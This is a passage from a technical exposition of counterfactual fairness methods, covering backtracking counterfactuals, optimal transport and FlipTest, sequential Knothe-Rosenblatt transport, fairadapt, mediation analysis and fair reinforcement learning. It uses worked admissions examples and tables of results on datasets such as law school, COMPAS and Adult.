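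In the admissions model, backtracking changes nothing. Group membership depends only on its own background variable U_A, which affects nothing else directly, so the applicant's counterfactual marks are still 64 and 59. The two approaches diverge when group membership shares causes with other variables. Suppose family history H determines the group, so that A = H, and also affects grades directly:

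M1 = 50 + 4A + 6H + U1.

Setting A to 1 for the applicant with U1 = 4 leaves the family history the same, so grades rise only from 54 to 58. Under backtracking, belonging to group 1 requires a different family history, and grades rise to 64. The second increase is larger because it includes the difference in family history that comes with belonging to group 1. Liu and colleagues mention fairness as one area where such counterfactual questions matter.

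This answers only part of the objection. The equations still treat grades as separate from group membership, which is what Kohler-Hausmann and Hu dispute. Backtracking also requires a choice among all the histories that could have led to the other group. Liu and colleagues choose those that change the background variables least, measured by squared distance, and describe this as a modelling choice. The result then depends on how much a change in family history counts relative to, say, a change in effort, and no data determine those relative weights. As more of the background changes, it also becomes harder to say that the counterfactual still concerns the same applicant.

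## Matching people across groups with optimal transport

Computing a counterfactual version of a person from a causal model requires someone to supply the model. In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2024) consider this unrealistic for most applications. Experts would have to agree on the causal graph, the form of each equation and often the distribution of the background variables, and they would have to do this again for every new dataset. Algorithms can search for the graph instead, but they slow down drastically as the number of variables grows, and a graph without equations is not enough to compute a counterfactual.

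A causal model that fits imperfectly can also produce counterfactuals with impossible values. When De Lara and colleagues applied a linear causal model to the law school data, some students' counterfactual grade averages exceeded the maximum of 4.0. Changing only the protected attribute requires no causal model, but it can produce unlikely combinations of traits. For example, the counterfactual for a man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg would be a woman with the same height and weight, which would be very unusual.

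A third approach, optimal transport, uses the observed distribution of features in each group. It pairs members of one group with similar members of the other, so that the counterparts' features as a whole are distributed like the other group's. When De Lara and colleagues applied it to the measurements of 247 men and 260 women, the man's counterpart was a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg.

### Transport maps and couplings

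Let P0 and P1 be the distributions of features in groups 0 and 1. A transport map from P0 to P1 is a function T such that if X has distribution P0, then T(X) has distribution P1. For example, if 30% of group 1 have grades above 63, then exactly 30% of group 0 must have counterparts with grades above 63.

Sometimes no such function exists. Suppose group 0 has two applicants, with grades of 50 and 60, and group 1 has three, with grades of 55, 60 and 70. If each applicant in group 0 gets only one counterpart, at least one applicant in group 1 is left unmatched. A coupling allows a person to have several counterparts with different probabilities. Formally, it is a joint distribution π of pairs (X, X') in which X has distribution P0 and X' has distribution P1. In the example, we could match the group 0 applicant who has a 50 to the 55 with probability 2/3 and to the 60 with probability 1/3, and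 match the one who has a 60 to the 60 with probability 1/3 and to the 70 with probability 2/3. Each member of group 1 then has the same total weight. Every transport map defines a coupling in which each person in group 0 has one counterpart.

There are usually infinitely many couplings, and most are useless as counterfactuals. For example, pairing people at random is a valid coupling, but each person's counterpart is then unrelated to them.

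### The squared-distance optimum

Optimal transport chooses the coupling that moves people the least. With squared distance as the cost, it minimises

E[‖X − X'‖²]

over all couplings of P0 and P1. If P0 has a density and both distributions have finite variances, there is exactly one solution, and it is a transport map. This map is the gradient of a convex function, which generalises the idea of an increasing function to several dimensions.

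With a single feature, the solution is the quantile map

T(x) = F1⁻¹(F0(x)),

where F0(x) is the share of group 0 at or below x, and F1⁻¹ gives the value with that share of group 1 at or below it. A person at the 80th percentile of one group goes to the 80th percentile of the other. Keeping people in order minimises the cost because crossing over is expensive. If two applicants have grades of 50 and 60 and their possible counterparts have 55 and 70, pairing them in order costs 5² + 10² = 125, while pairing them the other way costs 20² + 5² = 425.

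When both distributions are Gaussian, with means m0 and m1 and covariance matrices Σ0 and Σ1, there is a formula for any number of features:

T(x) = m1 + B(x − m0), with B = Σ0^(−1/2) · (Σ0^(1/2) Σ1 Σ0^(1/2))^(1/2) · Σ0^(−1/2).

For a single feature, B is the standard deviation in group 1 divided by the standard deviation in group 0. Suppose grades have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5 in group 0, and a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 4 in group 1. A grade of 54 in group 0 is 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so it maps to 60 + 0.8·4 = 63.2. If the covariance matrices are equal, B is the identity and everyone moves by m1 − m0.

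Applying the quantile map to each feature separately can get the relationship between features wrong, so it is not a substitute for matching on all the features together. In the body measurement data, De Lara and colleagues found that it produced measurements that were not representative of the women in the data.

With real data, one solves a linear programme for the weight on every possible pair, or 100 million weights for two groups of 10,000 people each. The solution matches only people in the sample, so matching new applicants requires interpolation. On the law school data, with 800 students from each group, De Lara and colleagues got poor matches for unusual students, who have few others similar to them.

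### FlipTest

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020) was the first paper to replace causal counterfactuals with optimal transport. Its method audits a trained classifier by mapping each member of one group to a counterpart in the other and running the classifier on both. The people whose decision differs from their counterpart's form the "flipset".

Suppose the university in the admissions example admits everyone whose score, the average of grades and test mark, is at least 55. Moving from group 0 to group 1 adds 9.5 points, so the flipset is all group 0 applicants who score at least 45.5 but less than 55.

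Because the counterparts have the same distribution as group 1, group 1's acceptance rate minus group 0's equals the share of group 0 who would gain acceptance from the switch minus the share who would lose it. Two groups with equal acceptance rates may therefore still have large flipsets in which the gains and losses cancel out.

De Lara and colleagues report that Black, Yeom and Fredrikson found the counterparts they produced with optimal transport to be almost identical to those from causal models. This finding was limited to particular datasets and did not establish when to expect such agreement.

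### The fairness criterion restated with couplings

De Lara and colleagues turned the idea into a general framework. Their transport-based counterfactual model consists of one coupling for each ordered pair of groups. Each coupling must reproduce the two groups' observed distributions, and reversing the direction must give the same pairs in reverse. A predictor h is fair relative to these couplings if

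h(x, a) = h(x', a')

for all pairs (x, x') that the couplings produce, apart from a set of pairs with probability zero.

Ordinary counterfactual fairness can also be stated as a requirement of equal predictions within every pair, where a causal model pairs each person's actual features with their counterfactual features. The causal and transport versions differ only in how they form the pairs. Both imply demographic parity when the pairs reproduce the observed feature distribution of each group, because predictions that are equal within every pair must have the same distribution in both groups.

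The choice of coupling determines how strict the criterion is. If we pair people at random, anyone in one group may be paired with anyone in the other, so only a constant prediction passes. But De Lara and colleagues prove that for any classifier that satisfies demographic parity, there is some coupling under which it also counts as counterfactually fair. They prove this by pairing accepted people with accepted people and rejected people with rejected people, at random within each class. A company that hires at equal rates but selects carefully in only one group could use such a coupling to present its decisions as fair. De Lara and colleagues warn of this risk and argue that anyone who uses the criterion must be able to justify the coupling.

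### Training with a transport penalty

To train a fair predictor, De Lara and colleagues add a penalty for differences within pairs. They minimise

E[loss(h(X, A), Y)] + λ · Σ_a P(A = a) · Σ_{a'≠a} E[(h(X_a, a) − h(X_a', a'))²],

where the pair (X_a, X_a') comes from the coupling of groups a and a', and λ sets the weight of fairness against accuracy. In the admissions example, the university's original score differs by 9.5 points within every pair, so its penalty is 90.25·λ. The university's counterfactually fair score has a penalty of zero. For linear predictors on bounded data, they also prove that the objective reached by training approaches the best achievable value as the sample grows.

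They tested the method on four datasets:

| Dataset | Outcome | Protected attribute | Features | Training cases | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income over $50,000 | Sex | 35 | 32,724 | 16,118 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | Race | 6 | 4,120 | 2,030 |
| Law school | First-year average | Race | 2 | 13,109 | 6,458 |
| Communities and Crimes | Violent crime rate | Whether at least half the residents are black | 97 | 1,335 | 659 |

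The cases in the last dataset are communities, not people. De Lara and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the first two datasets and linear regressions on the others, using values of λ from 0.0001 to 10 and ten random splits of the data. They counted a case as fairly treated if its prediction agreed with those of its counterparts with a probability of at least 90%. For numerical outcomes, they accepted differences of up to half the average gap between two randomly chosen outcomes. This tolerance is generous, at about 0.56 standard deviations if the outcomes are normally distributed.

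On all four datasets, raising λ made predictions fairer by this measure but less accurate. A competing method that aims only at demographic parity generally lost less accuracy for the same degree of parity, but it improved agreement within pairs less. The measure also uses optimal transport couplings, although De Lara and colleagues computed them separately for the test data. The results therefore show that the penalty works as designed, but they don't show that the pairs are the right counterfactuals.

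The transport pairs were compared with those of a causal model only on the law school data. As training reduced the differences within transport pairs, the differences within causal pairs fell almost identically, and the predictions remained far from constant. But the causal model was linear, with the same shift for every student, and in theory the two kinds of pairs should coincide in that case.

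### When the optimal map is the causal counterfactual

The theory is a theorem of De Lara and colleagues. In an acyclic causal model, the optimal map gives the causal counterfactuals if four conditions hold:

- No feature causes the protected attribute, and the two have no hidden common cause.
- A person's features and group determine the background variables behind the features.
- The features have densities and finite variances in each group.
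- The causal map is the gradient of a convex function.

The first condition makes the distribution of counterfactual features equal to the observed distribution in the other group. Without it, transport maps people to the wrong distribution. In the family history example, the groups' grades differ by 10 points, but group membership itself accounts for only 4 of those points, so transport moves an applicant from 54 to 64 when the causal counterfactual is 58. De Lara and colleagues consider the condition almost always met in fairness problems. That is plausible for sex recorded at birth, but less so for race, since parents pass on wealth and neighbourhood along with race.

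The fourth condition holds in linear models with additive background variables, where the causal map is a shift. The admissions example is one of these, with a shift of (10, 9). We can check directly that transport finds it. Since group 1's distribution is group 0's moved by w = (10, 9), we can write any counterpart as X' = Z + w, where Z has the same distribution as X. Then

E[‖X − X'‖²] = E[‖X − Z‖²] + ‖w‖²,

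because X and Z have equal means and the cross term vanishes. The cost is lowest when Z = X, so everyone moves by exactly (10, 9), at a cost of 100 + 81 = 181. The applicant with grades of 54 and a test mark of 50 gets the counterpart (64, 59), as in the causal calculation. Nobody had to know that grades affect the test.

The result extends to some non-linear models. For instance, it holds if the causal map multiplies all features by the same positive factor before shifting them.

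### A failure with two mediators

Small changes to the equations are enough to break the agreement. Take two mediators in standardized units, with independent standard normal background variables:

M1 = U1 in both groups

M2 = U2 if A = 0, and M2 = 0.6·M1 + 0.8·U2 if A = 1.

Group membership does not affect M1, but it changes how M2 is generated, so that M1 affects M2 only in group 1. Each mediator has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, but their correlation is 0 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1.

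Consider a member of group 0 with M1 = 2 and M2 = 0. Abduction gives U1 = 2 and U2 = 0, so the causal counterpart has M1 = 2 and M2 = 0.6·2 + 0.8·0 = 1.2. For optimal transport we use the Gaussian formula. Σ0 is the identity matrix, so B is the square root of Σ1, and

M1' = 0.949·M1 + 0.316·M2

M2' = 0.316·M1 + 0.949·M2.

The table compares the two for this person and for someone with the values reversed.

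| Member of group 0 | Causal counterpart | Optimal transport counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 1.2) | (1.90, 0.63) |
| (0, 2) | (0, 1.6) | (0.63, 1.90) |

Transport gives the first person about half the correct increase in M2 and lowers M1, which should not change. The second person's M1 rises from 0 to 0.63 only because M2 is high, although M2 has no effect on M1 in either group. Both maps turn group 0's distribution into group 1's exactly, so a comparison of distributions would not reveal the mistake. Optimal transport selects its map over the causal one because it minimizes average squared movement, which is 0.21 for its map and 0.40 for the causal map.

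These errors also affect judgements about fairness. A score equal to M1 is counterfactually fair, since M1 is not a descendant of A, but FlipTest would still report people whose decision changes. For example, a rule that accepts everyone with M1 of at least 0.5 rejects the person at (0, 2) but accepts the supposed counterpart. The training penalty would likewise push the predictor away from M1, even though M1 is the only input that needs no correction.

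The counterpart also depends on the units. If we record M1 in units half as large, each difference in M1 counts four times as much in the squared distance, and the counterpart of (2, 0) becomes (1.98, 0.99). Increasing the weight on M1 further brings the counterpart closer to (2, 1.2), but we need to know the causal order to know that M1 is the variable to favour. A pure shift, as in the admissions example, avoids this problem because it is optimal in any units.

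De Lara and colleagues give an example where optimal transport fails to recover the causal map. In it, M1 = U1 and M2 = A·M1² + U2, and the causal counterpart of (2, 0) is (2, 4). The causal map is not the gradient of any function, so it cannot be optimal for squared distance.

### Each feature must move on its own

These failures are typical of acyclic models. De Lara and Ganassali (2025), in *What is a good matching of probability measures?*, study models in which the features have densities and each equation can be solved for its background variable. They prove that the optimal maps are the causal ones exactly when the causal maps have the form

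T(x1, …, xd) = (T1(x1), …, Td(xd)),

with every T_i increasing. Each feature has to move by its own increasing function, without regard to the other features.

The matrices of the two maps in the failure example show why:

| | Effect of old M1 on new M1 | Effect of old M2 on new M1 | Effect of old M1 on new M2 | Effect of old M2 on new M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal map | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
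| Optimal map | 0.949 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.949 |

In an acyclic model where M1 comes before M2, the old value of M2 has no effect on the new, counterfactual value of M1. An optimal map is a gradient, and the derivatives of a gradient are symmetric, so the effect of old M2 on new M1 must equal the effect of old M1 on new M2. If a map is both optimal and consistent with the acyclic model, both effects must therefore be zero.

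The admissions example passes because everyone's grades rise by 10 and everyone's test mark by 9. It fails if grades affect the test mark more in group 1, as when we added the term 0.1·A·(M1 − 50) to the test equation. The counterfactual test mark is then M2 + 5 + 0.1·M1, which depends on the applicant's grades as well as the old test mark. Even this mild interaction makes the optimal map differ from the causal one.

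The theorem suggests a check that requires no causal model. Moving each feature by its own increasing function preserves the ranks within each feature, so the rank correlation between any two features must be the same in both groups. If it differs, as it does in the failure example, optimal transport cannot give the causal counterfactuals of any acyclic model that meets the other conditions. Even if it is the same, the causal map might pair people differently than optimal transport does, for example by reversing their ranks.

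De Lara and Ganassali therefore caution against using optimal transport by default. An analyst who assumes only that the causal graph has no cycles and then picks the optimal map has unknowingly added a much stronger assumption. They find more support for maps that transport one variable at a time, following the order of the causal graph.

### Contradictions among three or more groups

With three groups, there is a further requirement. A person's counterpart in group 2 should be the same whether we move there directly or go through group 1:

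T(0→2) = T(1→2) ∘ T(0→1).

De Lara and Ganassali call this path independence. Causal counterfactuals always have this property when each person has a single counterpart, because passing through an intermediate group leaves the background variables unchanged.

Optimal maps need not be path independent. If we add a group 2 with M1 = U1 and M2 = 2·U2 to the failure example, the direct optimal map from group 0 doubles M2, so a person at (2, 0) stays there, which is also the causal answer. Going through group 1 takes the same person first to (1.90, 0.63) and then, by the Gaussian formula, to (1.99, 0.44). The two routes give different answers to what this person would have been like in group 2, so no structural causal model can produce all three maps.

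This contradiction severely restricts a predictor that must satisfy the criterion for all three pairs of groups. Moving the person at (1.99, 0.44) in group 2 back to group 0 halves M2, which puts them at (1.99, 0.22). The predictor must therefore treat (2, 0) and (1.99, 0.22) in group 0 alike. The round trip is a rotation of about 6.3 degrees around the average person, and we can repeat it indefinitely. The rotated points eventually come arbitrarily close to every point on the circle, so a continuous predictor must give the same value to everyone at the same distance from the average. People at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) would get the same prediction, and a linear score would have to be constant. Training with a penalty would not fully enforce this, but would push the predictor towards it.

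The problem cannot arise with only two groups, and it does not arise when every map is a shift. De Lara and colleagues require their couplings to be reversible but do not require path independence, so their definition does not rule out such contradictions.

Dance and Bloem-Reddy (2025) were the first to point out this constraint, according to De Lara and Ganassali. In *Counterfactual Cocycles*, they build path independence into the maps from the start. A cocycle, in this context, is a family of maps that fit together consistently. One way to get such a family is to give each group a an invertible function g_a from a common reference distribution to the group's features, and define

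T(a→a') = g_a' ∘ g_a⁻¹.

The reference serves as the background variables, so mapping a person from one group to another gives the same result whether the mapping is direct or passes through other groups. Maps with this property can always be the counterfactual maps of some causal model, but many families of such maps fit the same data, and the framework provides no criterion for choosing among them.

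Counterfactuals can be consistent and still be wrong. In the three-group example, routing every move through group 0 would remove all the contradictions, but the counterpart of (2, 0) in group 1 would still be (1.90, 0.63). De Lara and Ganassali examine a related construction that uses optimal transport to link each group to a reference distribution and then matches people by their position in it. If each background variable corresponds to one coordinate of the reference, under some smoothness conditions the features must either have no effect on one another or affect one another in both directions. Neither is true of an acyclic model in which grades affect the test.

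### Exempting a mediator

Matching people on all features at once also makes no exception for allowed mediators. The criterion requires equal predictions for the applicant with marks of 54 and 50 and the counterpart with marks of 64 and 59, even if the university accepts part of the difference in marks as legitimate.

Exempting a mediator requires matching only people who have the same value of it. Suppose the university regards grades as an allowed mediator but objects to the direct effect of group membership on the test. It would pair group 0 applicants who have grades of 54 with group 1 applicants who have the same grades. Their test marks differ by 4 points on average, so the applicant's counterpart has grades of 54 and a test mark of 54. This counterpart comes from the same mixture of worlds used to calculate the direct effect on the test, and treating these pairs equally removes that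 effect. As in that calculation, both groups must contain people with the same grades.

Holding the later mediator fixed, however, makes matching differ from the causal calculation. Suppose the university allows the test but objects to grades, so it matches applicants with the same test mark. The causal calculation adds 10 points to grades and leaves the test at 50, which gives marks of 64 and 50. If U1 and U2 are normal with equal variances, matching adds only 6.4 points to grades and gives 60.4 and 50. A test mark of 50 is below average in group 1 but above average in group 0, so the group 1 applicants who get it tend to have a lower U1 than those in group 0. Matching therefore compares people whose background variables tend to differ. Holding a mediator fixed is safe only if the features still to be matched do not affect it.

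## Transporting mediators one at a time along a causal graph

Optimal transport gave the wrong counterparts in the two-mediator example because it moved both mediators together, ignoring that M1 affects M2 but M2 does not affect M1. Sequential transport avoids this by moving one mediator at a time in causal order. The user has to supply a causal graph, but not the structural equations.

### The Knothe-Rosenblatt map

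The underlying construction dates from papers that Rosenblatt published in 1952 and Knothe in 1957. It turns one distribution of several features into another through a series of quantile maps, each for a single feature. F0 and F1 have the same meaning as before, and F0(x2 | x1) is the share at or below x2 among members of group 0 whose first feature is x1. For two features, the Knothe-Rosenblatt map is

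x1' = F1⁻¹(F0(x1))

x2' = F1⁻¹(F0(x2 | x1) | x1').

The second line finds the person's rank among members of their own group with the same x1, then looks up the value at that rank among members of the other group who have the new value, x1'. A third feature would be conditional on the first two, and so on.

In the two-mediator example, both mediators are standard normal in each group. They are independent in group 0, but in group 1 M2 = 0.6·M1 + 0.8·U2. A member of group 0 with M1 = 2 and M2 = 0 keeps M1 = 2, because M1 has the same distribution in both groups. Their M2 of 0 is the median among members of group 0 with M1 = 2, so it maps to the median among members of group 1 with M1 = 2, which is 0.6·2 = 1.2. The counterpart is therefore (2, 1.2), as in the causal calculation.

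Starting with M2 gives a different answer. M2 stays at 0, and M1 is 2 standard deviations above the mean for members of group 0 with M2 = 0. Among members of group 1 with M2 = 0, M1 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so the counterpart is (1.6, 0).

| Member of group 0 | Causal counterpart | Moving M1 first | Moving M2 first | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 1.2) | (2, 1.2) | (1.6, 0) | (1.90, 0.63) |
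| (0, 2) | (0, 1.6) | (0, 1.6) | (1.2, 2) | (0.63, 1.90) |

All three maps reproduce group 1's distribution exactly, so the data cannot tell us which order to use. Baptista, Bloem-Reddy and Hosseini (2026), in *Transport for Conditional Sampling*, explain that each order of the features has its own unique map. For Gaussian distributions, it is

T(x) = m1 + L1·L0⁻¹(x − m0),

where L0 and L1 are the lower-triangular matrices that give the covariance matrices when multiplied by their own transposes. In the example, L0 is the identity and L1 has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which is the matrix of the causal map.

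The Knothe-Rosenblatt map is also a limit of optimal transport maps. We saw that putting more weight on differences in M1 moves the optimal counterpart of (2, 0) towards (2, 1.2). With a weight of 100, it is (2.00, 1.19). Baptista and colleagues describe the general result. If the features have weights 1, τ, τ² and so on, in order, the optimal map approaches the Knothe-Rosenblatt map as τ shrinks to zero.

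### Why the causal order matters

Suppose each mediator depends on its parents, the group and a single background variable, and always increases with that background variable. A person's rank among people with the same group and parent values then equals the rank of their background variable. Finding this rank is the abduction step, and looking up the value with the same rank in the other group is the prediction step. Under rank preservation, an assumption that data cannot confirm, sequential transport therefore gives the causal counterfactual without requiring an explicit equation for each mediator.

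Sequential transport also works in cases where optimal transport fails. When grades have a larger effect on test marks in group 1, the applicant with grades of 54 and a test mark of 50 has a causal counterpart with grades of 64 and a test mark of 60.4. Sequential transport first moves the grades to 64. The applicant's test mark is 3 points above the average for group 0 applicants with grades of 54, and the average for group 1 applicants with grades of 64 is 57.4. If U2 has the same distribution in both groups, 3 points above average is the same rank in each, so the new test mark is 60.4.

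The maps also remain consistent with three or more groups. In the three-group example, where M2 = 2·U2 in group 2, the person at (2, 0) in group 0 maps to (2, 1.2) in group 1 and from there to (2, 0) in group 2. Mapping directly from group 0 to group 2 also gives (2, 0), whereas optimal transport gave different answers for the two routes.

### The algorithm

*Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2025) adapted the Knothe-Rosenblatt map to causal graphs by conditioning each feature only on its parents instead of on all earlier features. In the paper's graph for a German credit dataset with seven features, for example, the sixth feature has only two parents. If the graph is right, the other earlier features add no information about it once we know its parents, so leaving them out makes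 the map easier to estimate without changing it.

To find the group 1 counterpart of a person in group 0, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Sort the features so that each comes after its parents.
2. For a feature with no parents other than A, estimate its distribution in each group and give the person the value in group 1 that has the same rank.
3. For a feature with other parents, weight the members of group 0 by how close their parent values are to the person's actual ones, and the members of group 1 by how close theirs are to the person's already transported ones.
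4. Estimate the feature's distribution in each group with these weights, and again keep the person's rank.
5. Repeat until every feature has a new value.

The weights fall with distance along a bell curve whose width the user chooses. The result is a formula for each feature, so it applies directly to people outside the original sample, whereas joint optimal transport on real data matches only the people in it.

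Fernandes Machado and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated data and a member of group 0 with x1 = −2 and x2 = −1, whose score is 18.24%. The paper gives the score for members of group 1 as 1/(1 + exp(−((x1 + x2)/2 + 1))), but this formula appears to contain a sign error, since the published steps fit only if the last term is −1. The table shows those steps in percentage points.

| Step | If x1 affects x2 | If x2 affects x1 |
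|---|---|---|
| Change only the group | −10.66 | −10.66 |
| Transport the cause | +15.63 | +14.51 |
| Transport the effect | +38.18 | +34.24 |
| Total change | +43.15 | +38.09 |
| Counterfactual score | 61.40% | 56.34% |

Switching only the group would suggest that belonging to group 1 lowers this person's score, but the full counterfactual raises it greatly, whichever order the mediators are transported in. Changing the graph alone changes the result by 5 points. Joint optimal transport gives 56.5%, which happens to be close to the second graph's result.

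### fairadapt and allowed mediators

Plečko and Meinshausen introduced a similar method, fairadapt, in 2020. It also goes through the variables in causal order and keeps each person's rank on a variable given that variable's parents, but it estimates the distributions by quantile regression. Quantile regression predicts a chosen percentile of, for example, the test marks of applicants with grades of 54, whereas ordinary regression predicts their average. In its usual form, fairadapt converts everyone's data to what it would have been in one reference group. A developer can then train an ordinary predictor on the converted data.

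A user can exempt allowed mediators. Under the rule in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026), a path from the protected attribute may carry a difference if it passes through at least one allowed mediator. For example, if education is allowed in a model of salaries, sex may affect salary through education alone or through education and then employment. Sex still may not affect salary directly or through employment alone.

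In the transport calculation, an allowed mediator keeps its actual value. Its descendants still change, but only because of the switch in group and changes in their other parents. The admissions example shows the effect on the applicant from group 0 with marks of 54 and 50:

| Allowed mediators | Grades | Test | Score | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 59 | 61.5 | +9.5 |
| Grades | 54 | 54 | 54 | +2 |
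| Test | 64 | 50 | 57 | +5 |
| Both | 54 | 50 | 52 | 0 |

When grades are allowed, the test mark rises by the 4 points that come directly from group membership, but not by the 5 that would have come through higher grades. When only the test is allowed, grades rise by the full 10 points, compared with 6.4 when we matched people with the same test mark.

Allowing the test but not grades makes grades a recanting witness, so the data do not generally determine the effect along the forbidden paths. Okanović and colleagues give a condition that avoids this problem: if a mediator is allowed, every parent of it that the protected attribute affects must also be allowed. Where the condition fails, they rely on rank preservation to determine the effect. In the selective school example, half of each group attends a selective school, so rank preservation would mean that each pupil attends the same kind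 of school whichever group they belong to. That would rule out the model with an unfair effect of −30 percentage points and leave the one with an effect of zero.

### Comparisons on real data

Fernandes Machado and colleagues compared the methods on the law school data, which cover 1,282 black and 18,285 white students. They assumed that race affects undergraduate grades and the LSAT score, and that grades also affect the LSAT score. They used logistic regressions to predict whether a student's first-year average would be above the median. The table shows how much the predicted probability would rise on average if the black students were white.

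| Model | fairadapt | Optimal transport | Sequential transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 0.3810 | 0.3727 | 0.3723 |
| Does not use race | 0.1918 | 0.1821 | 0.1817 |

Changing only the recorded race would raise the first model's predictions by 0.22, so over half of its gap comes from using race directly. With a cutoff at 50%, the model identified almost none of the black students who finished above the median, but it would have identified 68% of them if given the data of their white counterparts from sequential transport.

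The close agreement between the three methods' averages in the table is weak evidence that the counterparts are right. Any method that reproduces the distribution of white students' features gives the same average change, whichever counterpart each student gets. An appendix to the paper also gives the averages for sequential transport as 0.39 and 0.20, which differ from the table's values by more than the methods differ from each other.

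The same reasoning makes disagreement informative. On two datasets with more features, some of them categorical, the average changes for the models that use the protected attribute were

| Dataset and comparison | fairadapt | Optimal transport | Sequential transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: women as men | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| COMPAS: non-white defendants as white | −0.02 | −0.07 | 0.02 |

Optimal transport estimates that non-white defendants would have a lower predicted risk of reoffending if they were white, while sequential transport estimates a slightly higher risk. At most one of the three methods can have accurately reproduced the other group's features. The causal graph may be wrong, the estimates may be poor, or the methods may handle categorical features badly.

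### Direct and indirect effects for each person

Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis*, use transported mediators to separate direct from indirect effects. They estimate two prediction functions, μ0 and μ1, which give the average outcome in each group for people with given mediators. For a person in group 0 with mediators x and transported mediators x*, the effects are

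indirect effect = μ0(x*) − μ0(x)

direct effect = μ1(x*) − μ0(x*).

Suppose test marks are the outcome and grades are the mediator. The applicant with grades of 54 has transported grades of 64. Group 0's average test mark is 47 at grades of 54 and 52 at grades of 64, so the indirect effect is 5. Group 1's average at grades of 64 is 56, so the direct effect is 4. Both effects match the earlier causal calculation. This calculation changes the mediator before the group, and the order matters if the effect of grades differs between groups.

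The method is meant as an alternative to assumptions about cross-world counterfactuals. It can describe a difference between groups without those assumptions, but a causal interpretation still requires that there be no hidden common causes of group, mediators and outcome. The term μ0(x*) also concerns a person in group 0 who has the mediators of group 1, and the paper acknowledges that such a person is never observed. Estimating this term requires enough real members of group 0 with similar mediators.

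Moving mediators one at a time also shows how much of the indirect effect arises at each step. In the admissions example, moving grades from 54 to 64 raises the score by 5 points, and then moving the test mark from 50 to 59 raises it by another 4.5. Only 2 of those 4.5 points come from the path through the test alone. The other 2.5 arise because higher grades raise the test mark. The step for a later mediator can therefore include the effects of differences in earlier ones.

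### Categorical mediators

Ranks make sense for grades and incomes, but not for categories such as type of employer. For a categorical variable, the 2025 algorithm fits a model to group 1 that predicts the probability of each category from the variable's parents. It then applies the model to the person's transported parent values and draws a category at random using the predicted probabilities. The draw doesn't depend on the person's own category, and running the algorithm again may give a different counterpart.

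The 2026 version removes the randomness. It represents each person by a list of probabilities, one for each category, and uses optimal transport to turn group 0's lists into group 1's. It then converts each new list back into a single category. Choosing the most likely category can distort the overall proportions. If every defendant has a 60% probability of a misdemeanour charge and 40% of a felony charge, this rule gives everyone a misdemeanour. Fernandes Machado and colleagues therefore offer a second rule, which assigns categories to everyone together so that the totals match those of group 1.

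However, the probabilities come from a person's other characteristics, so two defendants who differ only in whether they are charged with a felony or a misdemeanour start with the same probabilities. The method therefore gives each person a plausible category for the other group, but it does not preserve what was distinctive about their actual category, whereas keeping a person's rank does this for a numerical variable.

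The method was tested on simulated data with two numerical mediators and one categorical one, using 400 people in group 0 and 200 in group 1. Over 200 repetitions, joint and sequential transport gave similar average effects, and those from sequential transport varied slightly less. We should again expect similar averages, because the average direct and indirect effects depend only on the distribution of the transported mediators.

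On the COMPAS data, they compared the actual rate of reoffending among non-white defendants with the rate implied by the mediators and outcomes of white defendants. The methods disagreed:

| Method | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear structural equations | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| fairadapt | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neural networks that learn the structural equations | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
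| Optimal transport | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Optimal transport with a smoothing penalty | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Sequential transport | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.08 |

With sequential transport, most of the 8-point difference runs through the mediators, especially prior offences and the severity of the charge. The paper describes this as a breakdown of the difference between the groups, not a causal effect of race. Even as a description it is uncertain, since the total ranges from zero to −0.09 depending on the method.

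### Decisions repeated over time

Reinforcement learning trains a system to make a series of decisions that maximise a total reward. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential quantile matching to such systems. Its main example is PowerED, a study of 207 patients taking opioid painkillers. Each week for 12 weeks, a system used information such as patients' reported pain to choose between a short automated call, a longer automated call and a call from a counsellor. Earlier research suggests that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, perhaps for cultural reasons, so a system that uses these reports without adjusting for this might offer them fewer counsellor calls.

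The order of events determines most of the causal graph here, because one week's pain and call can affect the next week's pain but not the reverse. Suppose a patient in group 0 reports a pain score of 4 in the first week, which is the 60th percentile for that group. If the 60th percentile in group 1 is 6, the counterfactual score is 6. For the second week, the method finds the percentile of the patient's new score among members of group 0 who had reported 4 and received the same call. It then takes the score at that percentile among members of group 1 who had reported 6 and received that call. It treats the rewards the same way.

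The system then bases its decision on the patient's scores under every possible group, here the pair (4, 6). If the same patient had been in group 1, they would have reported 6 and the method would have inferred a counterfactual score of 4, so the pair and the decision would be the same. During training, each reward is an average over the groups, weighted by their sizes. An earlier method by several of the same researchers worked similarly but required the background variables to enter the equations as additive terms. Quantile matching requires only that each pain measure and each reward strictly increase with a single background variable of its own.

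Zhang and colleagues measured unfairness as the share of decisions that would differ if a patient belonged to the other group. In simulations where the background variables were not additive, their method was fairer than every competitor except choosing at random, and it became fairer as the number of people in the training data grew from 100 to 2,000. It earned lower rewards than systems trained without regard to fairness. The results for PowerED were as follows:

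| Share of decisions that would differ | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System that uses the attribute | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| System that leaves it out | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Earlier additive method | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Quantile matching | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

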